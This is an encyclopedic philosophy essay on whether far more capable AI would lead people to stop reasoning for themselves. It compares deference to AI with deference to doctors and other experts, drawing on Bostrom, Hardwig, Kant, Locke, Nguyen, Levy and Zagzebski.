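# Whether far more capable AI would displace human reasoning, and the comparison with deference to experts

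## The question: would people stop thinking for themselves?

AI would displace human reasoning if people stopped working through questions themselves because AI systems could answer them better. Discussion of this usually concerns superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all fields, though people raise the same worry about much weaker systems. An essay from USC Annenberg, a school of communication and journalism in Los Angeles, gives the popular version of the worry, which is that people would have no reason to question the conclusions of a machine that knows more and calculates faster than they do. The usual reply is that people have always lived among others who know far more than they do, and that having doctors and lawyers hasn't made patients and clients stop thinking.

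### Prediction, recommendation, loss

Displacement can mean that people will stop reasoning for themselves, that they should, or that they will lose the ability to. *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, an Edge essay from the years when IBM's Watson was the obvious example of a clever machine, includes everyday cases relevant to all three.

Hardly anyone now does large calculations with pencil and paper, because a calculator is much faster and almost never wrong. Someone who predicted this in 1950 would have been right about how people would behave, whether or not the change was good.

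Suppose a diagnostic program has a better record than any human diagnostician, and a doctor is choosing a treatment. According to the essay, she would have a moral obligation to use the program's results. This recommendation would be no less sound if many doctors ignored it.

Another case is a driver who has followed a satnav for ten years and cannot find her way across town when her phone dies. She has either lost the ability to navigate on her own or never developed it. Nobody recommended this, and she may not have noticed it happening.

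### A patient and a doctor

A man has had a cough for two months, and his doctor tells him it is asthma. He believes it because she said so. Philosophers call it testimony when someone comes to believe something because another person said or wrote it. The doctor is an expert because she knows a great deal about medicine, and much more than most people do. She is also an epistemic authority for him, meaning a source in a substantially better position than he is to find the truth about medicine.

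*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) treats expertise as an absolute threshold and authority as a relation between two parties. A family doctor talking to a professor of respiratory medicine is still an expert, but she is not an authority on asthma for the professor. A second-year medical student is not yet an expert in anything, but could be an authority for a man with a cough.

Deference is adopting a source's view because it is the source's view. If a doctor shows a patient his breathing tests and explains why they point to asthma, and the patient understands the explanation and finds it convincing, he is no longer merely deferring, because he has some reasons of his own. Most consultations involve both deference and the patient's own reasoning. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes deference on hard problems as relying on something because one perceives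 it as more capable than oneself. That perception can be wrong, since a confident quack can attract deference as easily as a good doctor can.

Some of this vocabulary fits AI systems less well than it fits doctors. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a thesis in social epistemology (the branch of philosophy that studies how people get knowledge from one another), points out that philosophers usually define testimony as requiring an intention to communicate, which present-day AI systems probably lack. In *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, Majszak and Sartori (2026) defend a narrower comparison between AI and experts, meant to show only that an AI system can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert. The narrower comparison is enough for the question of displacement, since a person can adopt an answer because a machine gave it, whether or not the machine meant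 anything by it.

### The argument for displacement

With those terms in hand, the worry becomes an argument with four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI systems will be more reliable than people on nearly every question.
2. It is rational to defer to a source known to be more reliable.
3. People will do so.
4. Whoever defers on a question does not reason about it.
5. So people will stop reasoning about nearly everything.

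The conclusion is a prediction, but someone who doubts premise 3 could still use premises 1, 2 and 4 to conclude that people ought to stop reasoning about nearly everything. Showing that people would also lose the ability to reason requires a further premise, that people lose the skills they do not use.

Premise 2 sounds like common sense, and an example shows why. Suppose a woman answers yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, a system answers them correctly 95% of the time, and their errors are independent. Over 1,000 questions, they will disagree on about 320. The system will be right on about 285 of those and she will be right on about 35. If she always goes with her own answer, she will get about 250 more questions wrong than if she always defers to the system. Overruling the system helps only when she can identify cases where she is more likely than the system to be right.

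Lange calls this kind of reasoning the track-record argument. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski goes further and defends preemption, the view that an authority's word should replace one's own reasons entirely. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), by contrast, argues that an AI system cannot have genuine expertise, so even high accuracy does not oblige people to rely on it. A more ordinary difficulty is that the systems' greater reliability must be "known". Even if premise 1 is true and they are more reliable, someone still has to find that out for the kind of question at hand.

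Premise 3 depends less on premise 2 than the numbering suggests, because people might defer simply to save effort. Contributors to Imagining the Digital Future's *The Essays*, a collection on human resilience and AI, fear this, and one calls the resulting state "happy addiction", but fears are weak evidence. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) summarises research in which users range from instrumental reliance, using the system as a tool for a purpose they have set, to near-total deference. The type of reliance varies by task, field and the user's own expertise. So "people will do so" is already true of some people on some tasks. It can also come true where premise 1 is false, because people could cede authority to machines that are "basically clueless", which was the main fear in the Edge essay.

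This argument is easy to confuse with a related argument about who makes decisions. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* starts from AI systems that are much more competent than humans at making decisions, infers that people will give them most decisions wherever competence matters, and concludes that humans will lose control of the future. But a person could hand over a decision and still think hard about it, as shareholders do with a company's managers, or could keep every decision and make each one by asking a machine.

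### Bostrom's principle of epistemic deference

The best-known statement of premises 1 and 2 is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the principle of epistemic deference. In *Superintelligence* (2014, p. 211), he wrote that a future superintelligence's beliefs would probably be more likely than ours to be true on most topics, and that we "should therefore defer to the superintelligence's opinion whenever feasible".

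Bostrom was asking a narrower question than the wording of the principle of epistemic deference suggests. He wanted to know which final goal to give a superintelligence, supposing that its builders could install any goal. He thought they would be foolish to specify their own moral views as the goal. No ethical theory has majority support among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong, and earlier generations held moral beliefs that now look appalling. Present convictions very likely contain grave mistakes too, and a fixed goal would make those mistakes permanent. He proposed that the builders specify an abstract condition and leave the superintelligence to work out what satisfies it. His main example is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what humanity would want if it knew more, thought faster and had grown up farther together. The principle generalises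 the reasoning behind this proposal, that people should give a superintelligence some of their cognitive work because it is better at it.

The principle began as advice to designers who face one choice with enormous stakes. Bostrom did not predict in that passage that anyone would follow it. In an endnote, he makes an exception for topics where people have good reason to think their own beliefs are more accurate. His example is what a person is thinking at a given moment, if the superintelligence cannot scan her brain. Short versions of the principle, such as the EA Forum entry *Principle of epistemic deference*, leave out both this exception and the phrase "on most topics".

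The second half of the endnote is more interesting on the question of displacement. Bostrom observed that one could drop the exception if the superintelligence had access to our opinions, because people could then also defer to it on when to trust those opinions. In the arithmetic above, the woman still picked out the cases where she knew better. Under Bostrom's refinement, she would leave that to the superintelligence too. He set aside a few special cases, in which the superintelligence might have to explain what it is rational to believe from a person's own point of view.

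He saw value in things besides better answers. When he set out Yudkowsky's reasons a few pages later, he allowed that people might resent losing their autonomy even under a perfectly benevolent superintelligence, and might prefer to make their own way even if they sometimes fumbled. Someone can accept that a machine would judge better and still want people to use their own judgement while they listen to it.

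### Better than whom?

"More reliable than people" could mean more reliable than the average person or more reliable than the best specialist in each field, and the argument works on only one of these readings. The first is a much weaker condition, which any competent cardiologist meets on heart disease.

Suppose that on some medical question the average person is right 40% of the time, an AI system 80% and the best specialist 90%. The system is an authority for the average person, but a patient who can reach the specialist does better to ask her. The specialist has little reason to defer to the system, so she continues to reason and other people continue to rely on her conclusions. The system is one more adviser, and a patient who gets different answers from it and the specialist has a new problem to think about. Premise 2 applies to everyone, including the people whose reasoning everyone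 else depends on, only when the system is known to beat the best specialist in nearly every field. Even that may not be enough, because a specialist's reasoning still adds something if she gets better results working with the system than the system gets alone.

In late 2026 AI systems meet the stronger condition in some areas and the weaker one in others. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and has helped to solve long-open problems that no specialist had solved. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system learns its way around unfamiliar environments, it was more efficient than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It is less reliable at computer work, where OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at roughly 40 minutes per task. In medicine, Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool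 that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) covered a study, published in *Science* on 22 October, in which the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) notes that the comparison was with generalists in a controlled simulation. A patient with a complex case would normally go on to a specialist, so this result establishes only the weaker condition.

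### The reply from experts

The reply is that the same argument would apply to human specialists. For nearly every question a layperson faces, some specialist is already more reliable. If it is rational to defer to specialists, people do defer to them, and whoever defers does not reason, then laypeople reason about almost nothing. That is plainly false, so the original argument must also be wrong somewhere, or at least need an extra assumption about AI.

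The patient's case suggests that premise 4 is true of the single question he handed over, but not of the questions around it. He deferred on the diagnosis. Before that, he had worked out whether a cough was worth an appointment and what to mention there, and he had formed some view of whether this doctor was any good. Afterwards he has to decide whether to put up with a daily inhaler and, if he works in a bakery and the flour makes things worse, whether to look for another job. Fair Observer's *The Death of the Expert?* (2026) makes a similar point about citizens in general, who have to interpret what experts think and react to it. AI Impacts lists, as a key counterargument to its own argument about control, that people do not generally seem to become disempowered by having software far superior to them.

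People who live among experts may still think for themselves only because experts are expensive, slow and narrow. In that case, premise 3 is the one that fails for human experts, since people defer much less often than they would if asking were easy, and a cheap and general AI system would remove that obstacle. The reply carries over to AI if deferring always leaves a person with reasoning to do, but not if people reason mainly because they have no one to ask. A critic of the reply will therefore stress three differences between an AI system and a doctor: breadth, availability and the size of the gap in ability between the adviser and the person asking.

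The first difference between a far more capable AI and a human expert is breadth. An expert knows one field, or a few, so a person who defers on one subject is often an authority on another. A doctor asks a lawyer about her lease, and the lawyer asks a doctor about his cough. The patient still had to think for himself about his job, his money and which doctor to see, partly because those questions lay outside the doctor's field. A system that was better in every field could answer them too. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the mind, contrasts search engines, which returned a list of competing sources for the user to compare, with conversational systems that work as general-purpose "oracles" and return one synthesis. It describes the change as a transfer of epistemic agency, because users can let the system judge which sources to trust. The contrast probably overstates how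 much people compared sources when they used search engines. They could always stop at the first result, although the other sources were there if they wanted to compare them.

The easier advice is to get, the more questions are worth asking. Seeing an expert takes time and often money, so people save it for things that seem serious and think about the rest themselves. Bostrom's "whenever feasible" therefore rules out a great deal of deference to human experts, but very little to a system that answers in seconds for almost nothing. AI Impacts observes that its own argument may also work if AI is cheaper or faster than people rather than better at thinking. Similarly, it seems that a system could displace a good deal of everyday reasoning without being better at it than the person who asks. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* mentions rewording emails among the tasks for which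 many people now grant authority to generative AI, and few of them would ever have consulted an expert about that. A defender of the reply can answer that somebody still has to notice that there is a question and ask it in a useful way, which is also reasoning, although a system that offered advice unasked would take over some of that work.

The size of the gap affects whether a person can keep any check on the source. The doctor has some years more training than her patient, but he can follow part of her explanation and take the test results to another doctor. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that all theories of political authority assume that the people who govern and the people they govern have roughly comparable minds, and that nobody has examined this assumption because it has always held. One of his examples is the legal philosopher Joseph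 Raz, who holds that an authority is legitimate when following it helps people act on reasons they already have. On Raz's account, people need not understand the authority's reasoning, but they must be able to assess its track record, and Rost thinks a radical gap in capability threatens even this.

Rost writes about government by a hypothetical superintelligence, so applying his point to belief is an argument by analogy, and the analogy holds better for some questions than for others. The patient can notice that he has stopped coughing without knowing anything about lungs. When results come soon and anyone can see them, people can check a source's track record however clever the source is. A person who asks whether a pension policy will look wise in fifty years, or what she ought to want from her life, has much less to check the answer against. Lange adds that AI systems do not show the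 hesitation and self-doubt that sometimes help people recognise when a human expert is out of her depth. That is too sweeping for current chatbots, which often do voice doubt, but a user who cannot judge the answers will struggle to judge whether the doubts come in the right places.

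## Epistemic dependence, and what thinking for oneself can mean

The man who believed his doctor about his asthma had very little evidence of his own. He had only her word and a cough, which many other conditions also cause. This is epistemic dependence, because his belief relied on evidence that she held.

Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts with a list of things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat was a premature ventricular contraction. He could imagine getting the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. There was too much to gather in a lifetime, and he would need years of training to understand much of it.

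### Good reasons without evidence

Hardwig described a layperson B who has good reasons to believe that an expert A has good reasons to believe some claim p. B has no evidence for p in Hardwig's sense, which covers anything that counts towards establishing that p is true, including sound arguments. B only has reason to think that A carried out the kind of inquiry that produces such evidence.

The formula also fits a driver who takes a petrol station attendant's word that her oil is fine, and nobody would call the attendant an expert. With experts, the inquiry was long and systematic, and the layperson may lack much more than the time to repeat it:

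1. B has not carried out the inquiry.
2. B is not competent to carry it out, and perhaps never could be.
3. B cannot judge how good A's evidence is.
4. B may not even understand the evidence, or see how it supports p.

Epistemic dependence comes in degrees. Hardwig thought he could follow a study of how mass media affect voters but couldn't judge whether it was good. He was worse off with relativity, because he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the books that supported his belief.

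He held that B's belief can be rational even if all four are true of B, and argued that the alternative is absurd. If a belief were rational only when the believer had first-hand evidence for it, people would become less rational as their society learned more, because each of them would have such evidence for a smaller share of their beliefs. A villager who had seen for herself most of what she believed would be more rational than a modern person who believes in viruses but has never looked down a microscope.

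Hardwig's claim that B's reasons are not evidence for p at all is more doubtful. He argued that the case for p gets no stronger when B finds out that A has evidence, and that every chain of people relying on one another has to end with someone who has looked into the matter. But when a reliable doctor diagnoses asthma, asthma becomes more probable given what the patient knows, and many people would call anything that makes a claim more probable evidence for it. Hardwig anticipated this objection and replied that most of his argument holds as long as B's reasons depend on A's, which they do. If the doctor was guessing, the patient's excellent reasons for trusting her don't make the diagnosis any better founded.

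### Refusing to think for oneself

Hardwig argued that people may rely on experts and that sometimes they must. A layperson might learn enough to check what experts tell him on one subject, or a few, but not on everything he has beliefs about. On the other subjects, his own judgement is worse than the expert's. Hardwig concluded that he ought not to make up his own mind on those subjects, and that rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself.

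In a footnote about a patient whose doctors disagree, Hardwig wrote that the patient should not diagnose himself, even after reading a little about his problem. On Hardwig's view, a layperson may raise some very good objections, but only someone with the expert's training can tell which ones are good. The layperson therefore has to let the experts decide, and may have to accept that an objection fails while it still seems right to him. This is a view about how people ought to form beliefs, not a prediction about how they will. It supports premise 2 of the argument for displacement, that it is rational to defer to a source known to be more reliable.

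He allowed that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer if he has grounds to think that the expert has a stake in the answer, is lying, won't admit a mistake, or is covering for colleagues or giving in to pressure from them. Such suspicions are a better objection from a layperson than from another expert, because colleagues can test a biased researcher's arguments and find the fault, while the layperson has only the researcher's character to go on.

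Hardwig thought that a layperson who cannot rank disagreeing experts should suspend belief or, if he can't, settle on a belief and admit that its basis isn't rational. That seems right for beliefs but too pessimistic for decisions. Suppose two surgeons disagree about whether to operate on a man's knee. He can have no opinion about which of them is right and still choose sensibly to try six months of physiotherapy, because he can have the operation later but cannot undo it. Because the surgeons disagree, he has to do this reasoning himself.

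The formula has a harder problem. B is supposed to have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, but Hardwig also held that someone without A's knowledge can't really tell whether A is an expert, beyond spotting the more obvious quacks. His solution was to ask other experts. If his doctor sent him to a cardiologist, he could ask that doctor and other local doctors which cardiologists were good. This adds a person C, whom B trusts about A. He admitted that this extends the dependence without escaping it. At some point in this chain, B must be able to recognise a trustworthy source without being an expert, and the formula doesn't show how.

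### Ninety-nine authors

Experts depend on one another just as heavily. Hardwig's example is a 1983 article on charmed particles, short-lived particles that contain a charm quark. It has 99 authors and is about three and a half pages long. William Bugg, one of the authors, told Hardwig how the team had done the work.

The experiment belonged to a series that cost perhaps $10 million. Building the equipment and improving the accelerator took about 50 person-years. Around 50 physicists then spent perhaps another 50 person-years collecting data. Five regional groups divided up the analysis. They looked through more than two million photographs and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 that involved charm. One group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of the data. If the other groups worked at the same rate, the whole experiment took about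 280 person-years.

No single person could have done this experiment, and Bugg said no single university or national laboratory could have either. Many of the authors would not have known how the team arrived at a given number in their own article. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the results had required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Bugg expected another group to have a considerably better technique within three years, so even someone who lived long enough to do all the work alone would have wasted the effort.

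Hardwig reduced this kind of cooperation to a chain of five people, A to E, and used letters for what they know. To take a medical example, a cardiologist recommends a drug that slows blood clotting to a seventy-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat.

- A works in the hospital laboratory and knows how well her kidneys are working (m).
- B recorded her heart's rhythm and knows that she has atrial fibrillation, a common irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke (n).
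- C, a pharmacist, knows that A knows m. He also knows that if m is true, she can safely take a reduced dose (o).
- D, the cardiologist, knows that B knows n and that C knows o. She also knows that if both are true, the reduced dose will do the patient more good than harm (p).
- E, the patient, knows that D knows p.

The patient has no evidence for p beyond what the cardiologist told her, and the cardiologist did not measure the kidneys or work out the dose. Hardwig saw two acceptable answers to the question of who knows p. One is that people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence and perhaps without fully understanding what they know. The other is that only the community of A, B, C, D and E knows p, so the cardiologist and the patient may say "we know" but not "I know". The second answer preserves the old idea that whoever knows something must have the evidence for it,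 but it implies that the knower is not always a person. Hardwig thought the second might be easier to accept, and left the choice to his readers. He also mentioned a third option, denying that cooperative research ever produces knowledge, but found it unattractive.

Most philosophers accept something close to the first answer. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), most agree that people get knowledge from what others tell them, and they debate how and when this happens. On that view, the patient can know that the drug will do her good.

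What each person in the chain does matters more for the question of displacement. The pharmacist relies on the laboratory and the cardiologist relies on the pharmacist, but both draw a conclusion that nobody had given them. The 99 physicists relied on one another throughout and together put a few hundred years of work into the problem. People can therefore depend on others for evidence and still reason hard, and in physics that dependence makes most of the reasoning possible. The patient, E, is the only one of the five who adds nothing to the case for p. Someone who fears displacement could say that AI systems will take the places of A, B, C and D and leave every human being in the place of E.

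### Kant and Locke

Hardwig was arguing against a tradition that he represented with Immanuel Kant's rule "think for oneself". The best-known statement of this ideal is Kant's 1784 essay *What Is Enlightenment?* Kant defined enlightenment as a person's emergence from "nonage", the condition of a minor who cannot use his own understanding without someone else's guidance. Nonage is self-imposed when its cause is a lack of courage rather than of understanding. Kant thought most people stay in it because they are lazy and cowardly and it is comfortable. His example is a man who says "I have no need to think, if only I can pay", and who lets a book think for him, a pastor act as his conscience and a physician choose his diet.

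That is very close to premise 3, the prediction that people will defer, with comfort as the explanation. Kant also thought that people ought to resist deferring, and that those who don't will lose the ability to think for themselves, or never gain it. He says that a man who has never had the chance to use his own understanding is at first really incapable of using it, and that if he throws off his guardians, he will be unsteady jumping even a narrow ditch.

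Thinking for oneself is the first of three maxims in Kant's *Critique of Judgement*. He called it the maxim of a "never passive reason", and called the tendency to passivity prejudice. Hardwig directly contradicted this when he wrote that being rational sometimes means accepting passively and uncritically what others give us to believe. But Kant's second maxim is to think from the position of everyone else, and the third is to think consistently, so someone who followed all three would pay a good deal of attention to other people.

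About a century earlier, John Locke had set a stricter standard in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, where he argued that nobody can borrow knowledge. We might as well hope to "see with other men's eyes" as to know by their understandings, and holding other people's opinions makes us no more knowing, even if they happen to be true. In his example, a man takes it on trust that the three angles of a triangle equal two right angles, without going through the proof. The man has a probable opinion but not knowledge, which he could have had if he had used his faculties. Locke compared such borrowed opinions to fairy money, which is gold in the giver's hand but turns to leaves and dust when the receiver tries to use it. He also worried that people who take their principles on trust are easier to govern, and that whoever dictates those principles gains considerable power over them.

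Locke and Hardwig disagree less than they seem to. Locke let the man keep his opinion about triangles as probable, so they differ mainly over whether to call it knowledge. Nearly anyone could also work through Locke's example, since the proof takes a few minutes, whereas the charm measurement in Hardwig's took something like 280 person-years. Kant similarly blamed people for nonage only when they had the understanding but lacked the courage to use it, and he wrote that he had religion chiefly in mind. A woman who cannot interpret a trace of her own heartbeat isn't being cowardly. But Kant included the physician on his list, so he might still have expected her to think about some of what a doctor tells her.

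Hardwig called thinking for oneself on every subject a "romantic ideal which is thoroughly unrealistic". He argued that if he tried it, his beliefs would be uninformed, crude and untested, and therefore irrational. Matheson (2022), in *Why Think for Yourself?*, gives two everyday examples. Stan hears on a sports programme that Wayne Gretzky would still be the leading points scorer in the National Hockey League on his assists alone, without any of his 894 goals. Stan could add up the records of every game, but he would waste a lot of time and might well miscount. Luna learns the molecular formula of caffeine from a chemist friend. She could try to work it out from measurements, but she would be far more likely to make a mistake than her friend is to be wrong. Neither of them should bother, at least if all they want is the right answer.

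These examples are reasons not to think everything through for oneself, but they do not rule out doing so selectively. Hardwig said that he could choose where to establish his own independence, and that he did. The comparison with fairy money is harder to dismiss, because a borrowed belief may fail its holder when circumstances change. Matheson describes a man, Bill, who believes on good authority that butter is healthier than margarine. Bill then hears that certain studies were seriously flawed. He cannot tell whether to change his mind, because he does not know whether his source relied on them.

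In *Against Intellectual Autonomy*, Levy (2023) doubts that first-hand research generally leaves a novice better off than relying on an expert. He compares two people who believe that human activity is causing dangerous climate change, one because she has read up on it and the other because an expert told her. Both then hear that natural sources emit far more carbon dioxide than people do. The first is better placed only if she has met this point before and knows a good answer to it. The second can reasonably assume that climate scientists have taken something so basic into account.

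The two cases are less opposed than they seem. The experts have surely heard an objection that has been around for decades, but they may not have heard news about particular studies. It makes sense for Bill to go back to his source and ask. He can do that only if he remembers who told him about butter and realises that the news might matter, so he has some things to keep track of even when he takes a belief entirely on trust.

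### Three kinds of autonomy and one patient

In *Expertise and the fragmentation of intellectual autonomy*, Nguyen (2018) argues that people who have to depend on others for most of their beliefs can still think for themselves in several ways, though these ways interfere with one another. He was responding to Elijah Millgram, who argued in *The Great Endarkenment* (2015) that specialists can no longer follow one another. An argument about how to shield a nuclear reactor might start in particle physics, go through chemistry and end in engineering, and nobody could check all of it. Nguyen accepts this but denies that it ends intellectual autonomy, which he divides into direct, delegational and management autonomy. His examples mostly concern academics and other specialists, but the woman with atrial fibrillation can exercise all three kinds.

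**Direct autonomy** is understanding the reasons and evidence for oneself, which is roughly what Locke wanted. The patient can have a little of it. She can follow an explanation that her heart's irregular rhythm lets clots form, that a clot can travel to the brain, and that the drug slows clotting and so makes her bleed more easily. If the cardiologist gives her figures for her risks of stroke and serious bleeding, she can compare them, but she cannot judge the trials they came from.

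A little understanding can also mislead. Nguyen imagines learning an exercise for stiff shoulders from a physical therapist, finding that it works and teaching it to his friends. He doesn't know that it helps only people whose stiffness comes from hunching over a laptop, not from a car accident, and that it harms a few people with a particular nerve problem. The patient could make the same mistake by giving her spare tablets to a neighbour with palpitations.

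**Delegational autonomy** is choosing whom to trust for one's own reasons, while still holding oneself responsible for the result. Its opposite is what Nguyen calls intellectual servility, accepting anyone's claim to authority at face value. The person one trusts need not think the same way. Nguyen is bad at accounting, so he trusts his accountant precisely because the accountant thinks differently. The patient has to decide whether this cardiologist deserves her trust and whether a second opinion is worth the wait. Hardwig's exceptions apply here, for instance if she learns that the drug's manufacturer pays the cardiologist to give talks. She also has to decide how much to delegate. She may leave the choice of drug entirely to the cardiologist and still plan to raise it again if she starts to bruise badly.

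**Management autonomy** is keeping track of how different people's results fit together without examining how each was produced. Nguyen takes the idea from programmers, who use one another's modules by knowing what goes in and what comes out. He imagines someone who invents a better blood test for dopamine. She could explain how it works to every field that wants the test and let people adapt it. Or she could have them collect blood samples according to strict instructions and send them to her laboratory, which would return a single measurement and a list of what might have gone wrong. With the second arrangement, users understand less about the test but have far fewer ways to misuse it.

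The patient's kidney test is a box of this kind. She doesn't know how it works, but she knows that the dose depends on it, so she can ask whether a two-year-old result is recent enough. She also takes ibuprofen for a bad knee on another doctor's advice, and ibuprofen raises the risk of serious bleeding in people who take anti-clotting drugs. If neither doctor knows what the other has recommended, only she can put the two recommendations together.

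She cannot have as much as she would like of all three. Studying the biology of clotting leaves her less time for the overall picture, and the more she insists on following each step, the less she can draw on people whose reasoning is beyond her. Nguyen concludes that when using a result, a non-specialist should trust the package over her own shaky attempt to think it through.

### For ourselves, not by ourselves

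Matheson, borrowing a phrase from the philosopher Nathan King, says that autonomy requires thinking "for ourselves, not by ourselves". Someone who thinks for herself can get information, concepts and most of her arguments from other people, as long as she weighs the reasons herself. She must avoid mere deference, which means taking a view solely on someone's say-so without also thinking about the question.

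The word "also" matters to premise 4 because, on Matheson's account, a person can both defer on a question and think it through, in either order. The patient can accept that the reduced dose is right for her and then try to see why, with the leaflet and a list of questions for the pharmacist. If she reaches a different answer, she should still believe the experts, because her own conclusion isn't a good enough reason to abandon theirs. Her thinking doesn't change what she ought to believe about the dose, but it can still be useful, because a person who tries to follow the reasoning sometimes finds a question that nobody has asked. She might discover that the dose depends partly on body weight and remember that she has lost a lot of weight since the clinic last weighed her.

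She needn't do this with everything. Matheson describes a man whose partner tells him she has fed the dogs, and who won't believe it until he has examined the evidence. His independence isn't admirable, because he is failing to trust someone he has every reason to trust.

Levy would drop the word "autonomy", at least for how people should rely on one another. He imagines a planet whose philosophers count "shouting down" among the intellectual virtues and explain, when anyone objects, that, done properly, it mostly consists of listening respectfully. He thinks "intellectual autonomy" is nearly as misleading a name for a virtue that mostly consists of relying on others, and that it encourages people who tell everyone to do their own research. He would replace it with "intellectual interdependence", a term he takes from Heather Battaly, which means a disposition to think with other people and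 consult them.

Battaly wanted to keep autonomy as a second virtue. One of her examples is a woman who decides for herself that there is intelligent life elsewhere in the universe, a question on which nobody is reliable. Battaly thinks the woman was too autonomous, since there was no one she should have deferred to. Levy replies that the woman still went wrong by not listening to specialists, because only they could have told her that nobody knows.

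He also argues that deference always involves some judgement. People who defer look for signs of competence and consider whether other experts agree, whether the speaker shares their values, and whether what they hear is plausible. Even members of cults assess the doctrine to some extent. The patient does several of these things without any medical training. If the cardiologist mentions a stroke she has never had, she will realise that the notes may be someone else's. She also gives the cardiologist information that only she can supply. She still rides and falls off her horse a couple of times a year, which matters a great deal for someone who will bleed more easily, and the cardiologist won't know unless she mentions it.

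Levy considers the objection that groups often do better when some members are obstinate, and that people who see themselves as thinking with others may give in too easily. He answers that dissent is useful when institutions such as anonymous peer review give it a proper outlet, and that such dissent is itself a way of thinking with others. This is reasonable, but it broadens interdependence to cover deferring, consulting and disagreeing, so the idea no longer settles how much of the thinking the patient ought to do.

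Another objection matters more for displacement. Levy considers people who grow up surrounded by reliable sources and might count as having the virtue simply because they accept whatever they hear. He replies that no single concept can diagnose every intellectual failing. But a person with a nearly infallible AI system would be in much the same position. She could rely on it for everything, believe almost nothing false and do very little reasoning, and the ideal of interdependence might give us no grounds for complaint. Levy's claim that people never merely defer is less reassuring here, because his evidence comes from people listening to other people and the claim may not hold when they listen to AI systems.

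### What deferring removes

Premise 4 was that whoever defers on a question does not reason about it. When the patient accepted the cardiologist's advice, she did leave some reasoning undone. She did not interpret her heart trace, assess any trials or work out a dose. But she would never have done most of this reasoning anyway. She had not heard of atrial fibrillation before she saw a doctor, and without cardiologists she would have had a fluttering feeling in her chest and some guesses about it.

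Other reasoning remained after she deferred. She still has to consider how much she minds the risk of bleeding compared with the risk of a stroke, and whether she would give up riding to make bleeding less likely. Deferring also gave her new questions to think about: whether to trust this cardiologist, whether the kidney test is too old, whether to mention the ibuprofen, and what would be a reason to go back.

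So premise 4 is true only of the exact question handed over, as the asthma case suggested, and only if the person merely defers. The conclusion that people will stop reasoning about nearly everything requires the stronger premise that whoever defers on a question also stops reasoning about the questions around it. The patient's case shows that this doesn't follow from deferring alone.

It could still happen if she also deferred on the surrounding questions. She could ask someone else which cardiologist to see, whether the test is recent enough and even whether to sell the horse. Hardwig's formula allows any number of extra advisers. Logic guarantees at most that she will eventually have to accept someone's word, and she could do that out of habit. When she asks the pharmacist about ibuprofen, she defers on one more question, but she first has to realise that a painkiller for her knee might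 matter for her heart. An adviser that already had a list of her medicines could raise the question before she thought of it.

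## Epistemic authority: whether an expert's word should replace one's own reasons

The woman with atrial fibrillation has her own reasons to doubt the cardiologist's advice. Her aunt bled badly on a similar drug, and she has read that doctors give too many pills to people over seventy. On the total evidence view, she should treat the cardiologist's word as a very strong reason and weigh it together with her own. On the rival view, preemption, she should base her belief on the cardiologist's word alone.

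On both views, she will probably take the drug. They differ over whether her own reasons can still affect what she ought to believe. If they can't, then with a source that was an authority on everything, her reasons would not affect what she ought to believe about anything, and premise 2 of the argument for displacement would be even more far-reaching than it looks.

### Reasons that replace other reasons

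Joseph Raz developed the idea of a preemptive reason to explain how some people can have authority over what others do. We weigh most reasons against each other, as when someone deciding whether to walk to work weighs the exercise against the rain. A preemptive reason is a reason to do something that also replaces some of the other reasons for and against doing it. If two neighbours ask a surveyor to settle where their fence should go and agree to accept her decision, it gives each of them a reason to put the fence there and to stop acting on his own opinion about where it belongs. A neighbour who treats her decision as just another opinion to weigh hasn't accepted her authority.

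Raz also had a test for when someone has such authority, called the normal justification thesis. Following the authority must help people act on their own reasons better than they would unaided. For example, a ship's captain entering an unfamiliar harbour already has reason to avoid the rocks. If she will avoid more of them by following the harbour pilot's directions than by reading the chart herself, the pilot has authority over her steering. Keren discusses the thesis at length in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*.

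Keren agrees with Raz's followers that preemption applies to belief as well as action, but he points out that a government can create a new reason to act, while an expert cannot create a new reason to believe something just by saying it. When a government tells everyone to drive on the left, people gain an excellent reason to do so that they did not have before. A doctor who diagnoses asthma without good reason misleads her patient, because an authority on what to believe can only pass on the support that her own reasons provide.

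### Zagzebski's theses

Linda Zagzebski adapted Raz's account to belief in a 2012 book, then restated it and answered her critics in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). Under her preemption thesis, an authority's belief gives a person a reason to believe the same thing, and this reason replaces the person's other reasons on the question rather than adding to them. She presents this as an account of what it means to take someone as an authority.

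Two justification theses cover when a person should do so. Each depends on a judgement that she makes conscientiously, which means trying as well as she can to get the truth:

- **Truth:** she is more likely to form a true belief and avoid a false one if she believes what the authority believes than if she tries to work it out herself.
- **Survival:** she is more likely to form a belief that will survive her own conscientious reflection if she believes what the authority believes than if she tries to work it out herself.

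Zagzebski includes the survival thesis because she thinks people can check a belief against the world only by using the same faculties that produced it. On her view, the only test is whether the belief holds up under new experience and further reflection. This makes the thesis useful for moral and religious beliefs, where nobody can look up the answer.

Both theses let the person judge who her authorities are, so Zagzebski regards believing on authority as part of governing oneself. She also counts things that aren't people as authorities, such as GPS systems, though she thinks trust between people adds something a navigation system can't supply. Whether an AI system can be an authority in a fuller sense is a separate question.

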